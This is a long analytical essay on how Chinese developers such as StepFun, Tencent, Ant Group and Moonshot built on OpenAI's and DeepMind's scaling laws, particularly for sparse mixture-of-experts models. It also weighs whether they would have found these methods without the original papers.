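In June 2025, Li and colleagues at StepFun published Farseer, a formula that, like the OpenAI and DeepMind scaling laws, predicts loss from model size and data. They trained about 1,000 models over some 3 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, and used Step Law to help choose the learning rate and batch size for each.

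They objected to one feature of DeepMind's third formula, in which the loss from limited data, B/D^β, is the same for every model size. StepFun's measurements showed that larger models gain from extra data at a different rate. Farseer therefore lets every part of the formula vary with model size:

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N).

U(N) is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B(N) and A(N) replace DeepMind's constants B and β. In StepFun's fit, A is about 0.31 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion, so doubling the data cuts the data term by 19 per cent for the smaller model and 13 per cent for the larger one. Letting B and A vary with model size requires nine fitted constants instead of DeepMind's five.

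The team tested Farseer and DeepMind's formula, both fitted to the same data, on six runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for DeepMind's formula. Li and colleagues call this a 433 per cent reduction in error, but no error can fall by more than 100 per cent. The actual reduction is 81 per cent, which is still large. Two plans for the same budget often differ by only about 1 per cent in predicted loss, so an error of 2.68 per cent could hide which is better, unless it affects both plans alike.

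Farseer's accuracy depends on having trial models fairly close in size to the target model. When the team fitted the formula to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its prediction of the 6.4-billion-parameter models' loss was off by 0.60 per cent. With trial models of up to 5.4 billion parameters, the error fell to 0.06 per cent.

Its advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens is less well supported. Li and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter is about right for budgets of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs, but that the best ratio rises steadily at larger budgets. They note that recent Llama and Qwen models follow the same trend, but deliberate overtraining would also produce that trend. *Skaling* refit the Farseer runs and found that the best ratio falls instead.

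The choice of learning rate and batch size could account for some of this uncertainty. StepFun had derived Step Law from models of up to 1 billion parameters, but applied it in Farseer to models several times larger. If Step Law's learning rates or batch sizes suited the larger models less well, their losses would be too high, and smaller models trained on more data would look like a better use of a large budget than they are.

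## Tencent, Ant Group and Moonshot plan sparse models

The OpenAI and DeepMind formulas describe a model's size with a single number, N. A mixture-of-experts model needs two, because its training compute depends on the activated parameters but its loss also depends on the total. So a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose the sparsity (the ratio of total experts to active ones) as well as the number of activated parameters and training tokens. Neither formula accounts for the memory that extra experts take up or the communication between chips needed to send tokens to them.

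Three Chinese companies have published how they planned sparse models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, adapted DeepMind's IsoFLOP method for a model it released in November 2024. In July 2025, Ant Group fitted a scaling law to estimate how much compute sparsity saves. The same month, Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, reported how much it gained by adding experts and why it stopped adding more.

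### DeepMind's law for routed models

DeepMind had published a scaling law for sparse models in February 2022, a month before the Chinchilla paper and with several of the same researchers. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and three different ways of assigning tokens to experts. Their law is

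log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d,

where N is the number of activated parameters and E the number of experts. (The full version replaces E with a quantity that levels off when there are very few or very many experts.) The first term is OpenAI's power law in model size. For dense models the DeepMind team measured an exponent of 0.078, close to OpenAI's 0.076.

The third term mattered most for planners. With the best assignment method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, using base-ten logarithms. Doubling the experts then lowers the loss by about 2.5 per cent in a model with 100 million activated parameters, but by only 1.2 per cent in one with 10 billion. By the team's fit, the benefit disappears at 937 billion activated parameters. Clark and colleagues recommended 64 to 128 experts, with each token using one.

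They trained every model on 130 billion tokens and warned that their numbers held only for that amount. They expected that with more training, the benefit would disappear only at a larger model size.

Of the three companies, only Ant built directly on this law, using part of its equation but disputing its conclusion. Tencent's account of its scaling experiments instead cites OpenAI's 2020 paper and the Chinchilla paper, and Moonshot's passage on sparsity cites no earlier scaling law.

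### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters and activates 52 billion of them per token. Each token goes through a shared expert, which processes all tokens, and one of 16 specialized experts. Before training it, Tencent's team replaced the usual estimate of compute, 6ND. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) gives the new formula as

C ≈ 9.59ND + 2.3 × 10^8 × D,

where N counts only activated parameters. Tencent made the change to account for sparse activation and for attention over long texts, of up to 256,000 tokens. It does not derive the 9.59. If the excess over 6 is all attention, then by DeepSeek's way of counting it corresponds to a context of about 38,000 tokens for a model of Hunyuan-Large's shape.

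The second term is negligible for the final model but large for the trial models. At 10 million activated parameters, the smallest size Tencent tested, it is 2.4 times the first term, and the whole formula gives more than five times as much compute as 6ND. DeepSeek had introduced its own measure of model size for the same reason.

Tencent then used the critical batch size, as OpenAI had done in 2020, to estimate the least compute that could have reached each run's loss. With these adjusted budgets it applied DeepMind's IsoFLOP method to models of 10 million to 1 billion activated parameters, trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The lowest points of the curves gave

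N = 0.0059 × C^0.5305 and D = 3.2 × C^0.50.

The report's predictions imply a compute budget of about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOPs for the final model, about 3,000 times the budget of the largest trial. It does not state the actual figure.

| | Activated parameters | Tokens | Tokens per activated parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted optimum | 58.1 billion | 5.6 trillion | 96 |
| Chosen | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 135 |

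Tencent departed from the predicted plan because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, an argument it took from Meta's Llama 3 report, and because it wanted to use as much of its data as possible. By its own formula, the chosen plan takes about 12 per cent more compute than the predicted one. Of the large Chinese models discussed so far, this one's plan is the closest to what a published fit predicts.

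The fit's exponents add up to 1.03, though they should add up to about one if N and D together use the whole compute budget. At 10^21 FLOPs, near the top of the range tested, the two formulas would use only about 80 per cent of the budget. The fit also has no term for the number of experts, so Tencent could not have used it to choose 16 experts.

Tencent took sparsity into account when setting the learning rate. Each specialized expert processes about a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch, so its updates are noisier than the shared expert's. The team set the specialized experts' learning rate to about 0.31 times the shared expert's, using a formula that relates the best learning rate to batch size.

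### Ant Group's efficiency leverage

Ant's researchers asked how much compute a sparse model saves compared with a dense one. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, define efficiency leverage as

EL = C_dense / C_MoE,

the ratio of the compute that each type of model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the sparse model needs half as much. The team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find out what determines this ratio. It cites OpenAI's 2020 paper alongside Baidu's 2017 study as the basis of the field, uses DeepMind's fitting method, and measures model size in DeepSeek's way, by operations per token.

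Like DeepSeek, the team tuned the learning rate and batch size to each budget first. It then compared the best split of compute for dense models and for sparse models that activate 4 of 64 experts plus a shared one. Both types followed roughly DeepMind's equal growth, with exponents for model size of 0.54 and 0.51. But the sparse models did best with fewer activated parameters and more text. At 10^22 FLOPs, the fits give a dense model of 9.3 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, or a sparse one with 5.2 billion activated parameters trained on 320 billion. (These sizes are operations per token divided by six.)

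At Hunyuan-Large's compute budget, Ant's formulas give an optimum of 5.8 × 10^11 operations per token and 5.4 trillion tokens, while Tencent's fit gives 5.6 × 10^11 and 5.6 trillion. The results agree to within about 4 per cent, even though the two companies used different text and different designs and both extrapolated by a factor of thousands. Some of that agreement may be luck, given the faults in Tencent's fit, but it is better support for either result than the companies themselves provide.

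Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of sparsity by holding the computation per token constant and varying the total number of experts from 2 to 256. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, the loss fell as the share of experts in use fell, and it was lowest at the smallest share they tried, 0.8 per cent. They trained these models on more than three times the optimal number of tokens to imitate how companies overtrain their models.

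The size of the experts had a different effect. As the team replaced 64 larger experts with up to 512 smaller ones, again at constant computation per token, the loss fell at first and then rose. The best granularity, which Ant defines as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, was around 12 at all budgets. When the model distributed tokens unevenly among the experts, larger experts did better.

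Tian and colleagues combined the results in one formula:

EL = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²).

G is granularity, and Â is approximately A + 0.016, where A is the share of experts in use. The constant comes from the levelling-off that DeepMind's 2022 law allows for. The paper's figures follow if the logarithm of compute is to base ten and that of granularity to base two. At 10^22 FLOPs with a granularity of 12, the exponent is −0.65, which gives the following values:

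| Share of experts in use | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3.6 |
| 6.3% | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 9.4 |
| 0.8% | 11.2 |

Halving the share of active experts raises the leverage by less as the share gets smaller. The gain is 46 per cent when the share starts at 12.5 per cent, but only 20 per cent when it starts at 1.6 per cent. The formula also implies that the leverage cannot exceed about 14 at this budget, however many experts a developer adds. Granularity has a smaller effect. Increasing it from 2 to 12 raises the leverage from 5.3 to 7.2 when the share is 3.1 per cent.

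Ant tested the formula by building Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for its Ling 2.0 series with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token. The team trained it and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a large set of tests, against 44.0 for the dense one. The sparse model did much worse on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 against 48.0, and much better on one programming test. Overall, it performed about as well as the dense model with about a seventh as many parameters used for each token, which agrees with the predicted leverage of more than 7.

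This is a good test of the claim at equal data, which is what most companies care about. But the dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter and the sparse one on nearly 1,200 per activated parameter, both far above Ant's optimum, so the test does not compare each type of model at its best. The leverage also measures only arithmetic, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, and Ling-mini-beta needs almost three times as much memory for its parameters as the dense model it matched.

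In Ant's formula, leverage grows with compute, rising at a 3.1 per cent share from 4.5 at 10^20 FLOPs to 7.2 at 10^22. DeepMind had found the opposite trend. Tian and colleagues attribute this to DeepMind's use of a fixed 130 billion tokens, which they say probably left the sparse models under-trained. That explanation is not quite right, because DeepMind's models with 870 million activated parameters were trained on about 150 tokens per activated parameter, and Ant's own fit puts the optimum for that budget at about 65. The fixed token count can explain the trend in another way. Because every model was trained on the same text, the tokens per activated parameter fell from about 8,700 in the models with 15 million activated parameters to 150 in those with 870 million. If sparse models gain more from extra text than dense ones do, as Ant found, their advantage would shrink along that range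 even if size itself made no difference.

### Kimi K2 and the price of more experts

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and activates 32.6 billion of them. Its design closely follows DeepSeek-V3's, but it has 384 experts per layer instead of 256. Both models use eight of these experts for each token, plus a shared expert.

*Kimi K2* (2025) defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number in use, leaving out the shared expert. Moonshot kept eight experts in use and trained small models with sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, at budgets of around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs. At a fixed number of activated parameters, every increase in sparsity lowered the loss. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as those with a sparsity of 48. Models with a sparsity of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and those with a sparsity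 of 32, DeepSeek-V3's level, needed 1.15 times as much.

For experts with K2's proportions and a budget of 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, Ant's formula predicts savings of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.15 times. These values are close to Moonshot's at high sparsity, but at low sparsity Moonshot found a smaller benefit. Some of the difference may be due to the optimizers, since Moonshot used Muon and Ant used the older AdamW.

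Moonshot chose a sparsity of 48, although its curves showed better performance at 64. It explained that more experts make the infrastructure more complex, and that 48 balances performance against cost. Other figures in the report allow a rough estimate of the extra memory needed. At K2's dimensions, a sparsity of 32 would give about 0.70 trillion parameters, and 64 would give 1.38 trillion. During training, each parameter takes up six bytes for its value and its gradient, the record of how it should change. K2 needed about 6 terabytes for these, spread over groups of 256 chips. A sparsity of 32 would have needed about 4 terabytes, and 64 about 8. The step from 32 to 48 therefore added about 2 terabytes per copy of the model and saved 13 per cent of the training compute.

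Adding experts can slow training as well as increase memory use. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that with more experts, chips spend more time choosing between them, loading their parameters and exchanging tokens. Each expert also receives fewer tokens at a time, so the calculations become too small to keep a chip busy. At some point, reducing the theoretical number of operations no longer shortens the training run. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) makes the same argument in its title, and fits a joint law for total parameters, activated parameters, expert size and data to 150 sparse training runs. The 2020 and 2022 formulas and Ant's don't account for these hardware limits.

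The K2 team also considered the computation needed to run the model when choosing its number of attention heads, parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way. DeepSeek-V3 has 128. In Moonshot's trials, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. With an input of 128,000 tokens, however, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83 per cent, so the team chose 64.

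Moonshot used small experiments to choose K2's sparsity and number of attention heads, but its account of pre-training includes no formula for the 15.5 trillion training tokens. Training K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, close to the compute used for Hunyuan-Large. By Ant's fit, the best model for that amount of compute would have nearly three times as many activated parameters as K2 and be trained on about a third as much text, so K2 was overtrained by that measure.

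### Yang Zhilin and the step to Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive, gave a talk about Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2 that also handles images, at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. According to the Japanese site Timewell, he named three directions for scaling, which he called "Kimi's Scaling Strategy": token efficiency, long context and agent swarms, in which many copies of a model work on parts of a task. Timewell's columnist connects the strategy to OpenAI's 2020 paper, but that connection does not appear in the summary of Yang's argument.

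Of the three directions, only token efficiency concerns the relation between parameters, data and loss that OpenAI and DeepMind measured. It means improving the model more with each token. In DeepMind's third formula, that would lower the data term, B/D^β, without increasing D. If each token improved the model as much as two do now, the term would fall by about 22 per cent under Epoch AI's constants.

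When Moonshot announced K2, it wrote that it had made the model sparser "for greater token efficiency" on the basis of scaling-law analysis, and described the supply of training text as roughly finite. It chose the Muon optimizer for the same reason. It also had a language model reword some of its best training text, since repeating text brings less and less benefit. In one trial, an early version of K2 answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the same text, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten reworded versions. The 2020 and 2022 formulas treat tokens as interchangeable, so they can't guide a choice between repeating text and rewording it.

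*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed number of tokens between text and images during joint training. This problem resembles dividing a compute budget.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger than K2. It has 2.78 trillion parameters, activates 104.2 billion and uses 16 of 896 experts per layer. By the definition used for K2, its sparsity is 56, only slightly above K2's 48. At the rate of improvement seen in K2's trials, this increase would save about 5 per cent of the compute. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) claims that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. The technical report's abstract, in *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes this to the combination of new forms of attention, new links between layers, the expert design, and better training and data recipes. Most of the gain therefore probably came from changes other than higher sparsity.

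Moonshot had to redesign the experts to make 896 of them practical. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), an independent commentary, describes the two main problems. Sending each token's full list of 7,168 numbers to 16 experts would have saturated the links between chips, so the model compresses the list to 3,584 numbers first and expands it again afterwards. Chips holding popular experts would also have taken longer, leaving the others idle. To correct this, K3 uses the distribution of scores to calculate how much to favour or penalize each expert, and it moves experts between chips as demand shifts.

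The report also argues that developers of open models have neglected pre-training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, these developers had quickly improved reinforcement learning and long reasoning while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters, and Moonshot expected their progress to converge unless the base models grew. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion activated, focused more on processing long inputs efficiently. K3 activates twice as many parameters as V4 Pro and three times as many as K2. Scaling fits were still part of this planning. *Kimi K3*, a set of unofficial study notes by Diogenes and Oratis, lists scaling-law methodology among the report's pre-training topics.

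Other researchers now use the Chinese measurements as sources. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) cites the K2 report and StepFun's studies of Step Law and Farseer.

### Were scarce chips the reason?

The American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, may explain why Chinese developers turned to sparse models. A developer that cannot buy more chips can instead use a design that reaches the same loss with less compute. Moonshot's saving of 1.69 times is equivalent to having 69 per cent more chips for the same training run. Leverage as large as Ant's would more than make up for the fourfold disadvantage that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had estimated.

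The companies' explanations only partly support this theory. Ant comes closest. It found that sparse models do best on more text than dense ones, and described this as significant where "data is abundant but computational resources are limited". Tencent gives the general reason that the design makes training and use more efficient. Moonshot cites a shortage of text, the opposite of Ant's premise. Ant and Moonshot can both be right about sparsity, because Ant's finding applies when only compute is held fixed, and extra experts lower the loss when activated parameters and text are held fixed. None of the three companies mentions export controls when explaining why it chose sparsity, but this is weak evidence against the theory because a company may have commercial or political reasons to leave them out.

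Large sparse models predate the export controls on chips. Google trained them in 2020 and 2021, and the Beijing Academy of AI and Alibaba announced theirs in 2021. Developers with access to Nvidia's best chips build sparse models too, since they also save money by using less compute. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B uses 4 of 128 experts per token, the same sparsity as DeepSeek-V3. South Korea's A.X K2, part of a government programme to develop national models, has 688 billion parameters and activates 33 billion. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) adopts DeepSeek's form of attention and follows Moonshot's findings in using 64 attention heads.

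A limit on the number of chips favours sparse models, but the export controls also made these models harder to train by restricting the speed of the links between chips. Moonshot trained K2 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed with slower links to satisfy the 2022 rules. Sparse models depend on those links more than dense models do, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. Moonshot spread each set of experts over only 16 chips, the fewest it could, so that the chips could exchange tokens while they were calculating.

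Chinese developers were certainly short of chips. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions after K3's release because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Yet the company had tripled the computation per token in K3. Scarcity most plausibly strengthened an incentive to save compute that all developers have. Scarcity may help explain why Moonshot went beyond OpenAI's and DeepSeek's sparsity of 32, but the measured saving from that last step in K2 was only 13 per cent of the compute.

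## Would Chinese developers have learned this without the two papers?

Chinese developers have made many of their own measurements since 2023, but nearly always with an equation or experimental design that OpenAI or DeepMind had published first. It is hard to say whether they needed those tools, because a team that can borrow a good method has little reason to invent one. The answer also depends on which kind of knowledge is meant. To plan a model, a developer needs to know that loss falls predictably with scale, how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, how to measure the best division, and what the constants are for its own training text.

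### Who else had each piece

Baidu's 2017 measurements had already shown that error falls as a power law in data. In 2019, before OpenAI's paper appeared, a group at MIT predicted error from model size and data together. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes the work. The group trained networks at many combinations of model size and data size, on six collections of images or video and three of English text. Leaving aside a correction for networks that do little better than guessing, one function described the whole grid:

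error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c,

where n is the amount of data, m is the model's size and c is the error that remains however large both become. The researchers then fitted the function to the smaller combinations alone and used it to predict the error of the larger ones.

DeepMind's third formula, published more than two years later, has the same form as the MIT function. Anyone who combined the MIT function with the estimate C = 6ND could have used the same calculus as DeepMind to derive a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. But the MIT experiments were small. Their largest text collection, WikiText-103, holds about 100 million words, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 3,000 times as much.

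How to divide compute between model size and training text was much less widely known. In the time between OpenAI's paper and DeepMind's, several well-funded laboratories, including DeepMind, trained very large models on about as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Developers need only ordinary curve-fitting to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data. The constants in the scaling laws change with the training text and the architecture, so a careful developer has to measure them whatever others publish. A paper can still save that developer some trouble by explaining the procedure, which Meituan complained that OpenAI had not done.

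| Knowledge | Who had it besides OpenAI and DeepMind | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably with scale | Baidu by 2017, the MIT group by 2019 | A set of small runs |
| How to divide compute | No clear case before DeepMind's paper | Two runs of equal compute to test a rule, dozens to fit one |
| How to measure the division | Anyone who could fit curves, once they thought of the experiment | Mostly careful design |
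| Constants for one's own data | Nobody | 2 to 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, judging by MiniCPM and DeepSeek |

How much a Chinese developer would have missed without the two papers also depends on whether OpenAI and DeepMind would have kept the research secret, never done it, or published it later.

### If the results had stayed secret

If OpenAI had kept its scaling laws secret, it could still have released GPT-3 in May 2020, and GPT-3 was a public demonstration that scaling up models works. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on why such demonstrations matter. Wiener thought the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer."

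GPT-3 would have given away the regularity almost completely. Its paper included a curve of loss against compute, from which Gwern took the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

with C in petaflop/s-days. It gives 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. If OpenAI had printed the graph without the formula, outsiders could have recovered the numbers from the image, as Besiroglu and colleagues later did with DeepMind's scatter plot.

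GPT-3 was, however, a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and training data. It was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the Chinese teams that imitated its size in 2021 used even fewer. If Epoch AI's corrected constants apply to Chinese text, a balanced model could have reached Yuan 1.0's loss with about 41 per cent of the compute Inspur used. For PanGu-α the figure is about 18 per cent, assuming that training stopped at 40 billion tokens.

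The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided a partial test of what outsiders learn from a closed demonstration. In it, OpenAI announced that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. On the same machines, a ten-thousandth of a 100-day run would take about 14 minutes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

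OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a programming test, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graphs set GPT-4's compute to one, so readers can't work out the actual amount from them either.

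Readers could learn from OpenAI's announcement that forecasts work across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI also gave the form of its equation, which Baichuan fitted to its own small training runs six months later. Baichuan's case doesn't prove that the announcement alone would have been enough, because OpenAI had already published the equation in 2020 and the other scaling papers were also public.

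Nobody could have learned from the GPT-4 forecast how to divide compute between model size and training data. A team can forecast loss accurately even if it divides its compute badly. Suppose it trains every model on 1.7 tokens per parameter, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Model size and data then both grow as the square root of compute, and under Epoch AI's constants the two reducible parts of the loss shrink as C^(−0.174) and C^(−0.183). These exponents are so close that the total looks like a single power law plus a constant. The team's forecasts would be accurate, and nothing in them would reveal that at GPT-3's scale it was using about 1.6 times the compute it needed to reach the same loss.

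People also take secrets with them when they change jobs. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models. Chinese companies could have benefited from similar moves, but the researchers known to have moved between Baidu's laboratory and OpenAI went from Baidu to OpenAI.

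### If nobody had done the research

Without the scaling-law research, OpenAI might not have trained GPT-3. Anthropic, whose founders included several of the researchers behind OpenAI's scaling laws, has written that those results partly justified training the model, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *Just pivot to AI*. Chinese developers might therefore have lacked GPT-3's demonstration of scaling as well as the formulas, or had to wait longer for that demonstration.

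According to Hao, the decision was contested. Dario Amodei wanted to train one model on all 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips already counted as a large run. Many OpenAI researchers doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Good scaling curves must have helped Amodei's case, but other leaders backed the plan for reasons that had little to do with them. Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted the boldest attempt possible. OpenAI would probably have built a model bigger than GPT-2 even without the curves, though perhaps not 117 times bigger.

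Other companies were also building larger models. By early 2020 Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Successive models like these would eventually have shown that increasing size improves performance, but more slowly and less dramatically than GPT-3 did.

Hao, a journalist, doubts that a Chinese company would have been the first to invest heavily in an unproven technology. In early 2023 a Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a technology without saying what it would look like and what it would be good for. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, is a partial counterexample, because its founder says it bought its 10,000 chips mainly out of curiosity. But the cluster cost only about 155 million dollars, and High-Flyer began building it after GPT-3. The fund could also use it for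 trading if the research failed.

Without a demonstration that scaling works, Chinese developers would have been delayed more than they would have been without the formulas. The formulas show how to divide compute between model size and training data, which a company does not need to know unless it plans to use 10^23 FLOPs on one model.

### If the papers had come out later

If OpenAI's paper had appeared two years later, in January 2022, the Chinese models of 2021 would probably have looked much the same. Neither Huawei's team nor Inspur's reported using the paper's rule for dividing compute.

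A delay to DeepMind's paper would have mattered more, and its effect would have increased as budgets grew. For each of three compute budgets, the next table shows the plan given by OpenAI's formula and the share of that compute a balanced model would need to reach the same loss, estimated with Epoch AI's constants. The two larger budgets are those of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-V3.

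| Budget (FLOPs) | Plan under OpenAI's formula | Compute a balanced model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 135 billion parameters, 123 billion tokens | 45% |
| 8 × 10^23 | 620 billion parameters, 220 billion tokens | 27% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 trillion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 18% |

The losses in the last row are partly hypothetical. A dense model with 1.7 trillion parameters would be hard to fit onto chips and expensive to run, so a company would have had reasons to choose a smaller one whatever the formula recommended. Running costs give developers a reason to train smaller models on more text, as DeepMind's result does, and these costs helped to set the sizes of GLM-130B and MiniCPM. Developers can also see for themselves whether a small model is still improving after a trillion tokens, as Meta and Baichuan did.

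Commercial pressure would have corrected some of OpenAI's error without any new scaling law, though not quickly in China, where few developers had many users to serve before 2023. If DeepMind's paper alone had been late, OpenAI's advice would have gone unchallenged for longer. On the single question of how to divide compute between model size and training data, a Chinese planner in 2021 might have done better with neither paper, as long as they didn't copy GPT-3 instead.

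### The case that they would have found it themselves

Chinese developers might have discovered the scaling laws independently, because Baidu's study and the MIT group's would still have been public in all three of these scenarios. Together, the two studies contained the power law, the idea of predicting large models from small ones, and a formula with separate terms for model size and data. A Chinese team would have had to add only the compute constraint. But that step was probably harder than it looks, since OpenAI's researchers knew of the Baidu study and still got the division of compute between model size and data wrong.

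Another premise is that the methods are ordinary, and engineers in many fields do hold one quantity fixed, vary another and fit a parabola to find the best value. But the experience of Chinese teams suggests that getting the right answer takes more than fitting curves. Meituan's constants, measured two years after DeepMind's paper, still led to models that were too large. With a budget of 10^23 FLOPs, a team using Meituan's formula would spend about one and a half times the compute that a balanced model needs to reach the same loss. The MiniCPM team, with its 192 tokens per parameter, probably erred in the other direction. Both teams were competent and could check their answers against published ones. Without published answers, a team would have had less warning that the results from its small models were misleading.

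Chinese developers at least had a strong incentive to find the right division of compute between parameters and data. By Epoch AI's constants, it could have saved Inspur about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs on Yuan 1.0, enough to repeat DeepSeek's 80-run experiment about 36 times. Inspur did not act on this incentive in 2021, but it couldn't respond to a saving it didn't know was available, and it may have wanted a large parameter count more than a low loss. By 2023 Chinese developers were competing to offer useful models, so wasted compute would have hurt them more.

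Finally, scaling studies use far less compute than the runs they guide. DeepSeek's 80 runs used about 0.6 per cent of the compute for its largest model at the time, and even StepFun's far bigger study of learning rates and batch sizes cost little more than a million dollars. Checking OpenAI's advice would have taken even less compute. DeepMind did it by training two models with 10^21 FLOPs each, together less than 1 per cent of the compute used for Yuan 1.0. These figures exclude the false starts that come before a good design, and DeepSeek and StepFun could skip many of those because DeepMind and others had already published their choices. Even if false starts had multiplied the compute needed by ten, though, the study would have been worth doing for a company planning several large models.

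The argument about cost seems to me the most convincing of these, because no Chinese team would have had to be especially far-sighted. Just one of the many teams training large models after 2022 would have had to doubt the usual ratio of model size to training data enough to try two models at the same budget.

### The case that they needed the papers

But the earlier findings went largely unused. There is no sign that Baidu planned its ERNIE models with its own laboratory's curves. In 2021, two years after the MIT study first appeared, Rosenfeld still wrote that principled design was "currently largely lacking in the field" and that developers relied mainly on trial and error. This is good evidence that publishing a regularity is not enough to make people plan with it. However, it dates from a time when few organizations were training models large enough for a forecast to save much money.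 A method for predicting the result of a training run becomes much more attractive once the run costs millions of dollars.

The badly balanced models of 2021 don't show what Chinese developers would have done without OpenAI's paper, which was already available and recommended similar proportions. Chinese teams had not found the right balance by then, but neither had American and British teams. The models do show that Chinese developers copied the most famous model by default, and nobody in China publicly questioned its balance before DeepMind did.

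The best evidence that Chinese developers depended on the two papers is how much their later studies borrowed from them. Baichuan used OpenAI's equation, for example, and Tencent used DeepMind's IsoFLOP method. If Chinese developers had been close to working out these methods independently, one might expect at least one study whose design owed little to either laboratory.

Chinese developers' use of the published equations is weak evidence that they needed them, however, because researchers everywhere reuse published equations and a reviewer would ask why a team had not. Their later experiments are better evidence of what they could have learned on their own. Neither paper covered how to set the learning rate for an overtrained model or how many experts a sparse model should have, so StepFun, Ant and Moonshot ran large experiments to find out. These show that they had the skill and money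 for this kind of research by 2024 or 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2021, when PanGu-α's team trained three sizes of model and fitted no curve to them.

### Did publication speed up competitors?

In 2020 Gwern thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies" even after GPT-3, and an arms race even less likely. Gwern believed competitors had the machines and money to build a model of that size but lacked the conviction. As of 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3's release, Gwern knew of no dense model apart from GPT-3 that was larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one.

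Gwern called Chinese companies a "question mark". Gwern saw more interest in general AI and less hostility to scaling there than in the West, but also plentiful funding for surveillance and e-commerce that drew effort away from other research. Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α six months after Gwern's October 2020 count. In October 2025 Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

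*Just pivot to AI* argues that it was extremely risky, and unethical, to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret. Some critics of Anthropic's founders argue that the 2020 paper drew competitors' attention to scaling and that people worried about safety should not have published it.

This position is in tension with another claim in *Just pivot to AI*, that scaling remained a secret in practice, despite the public proof, until ChatGPT's success in late 2022 persuaded companies such as Meta. If that is right, the paper had sped up few competitors by then. Hao's reporting suggests the same for China. GPT-3 increased interest at Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu, but they treated large language models as one research project among several, and Chinese investors began funding them on a large scale only after ChatGPT.

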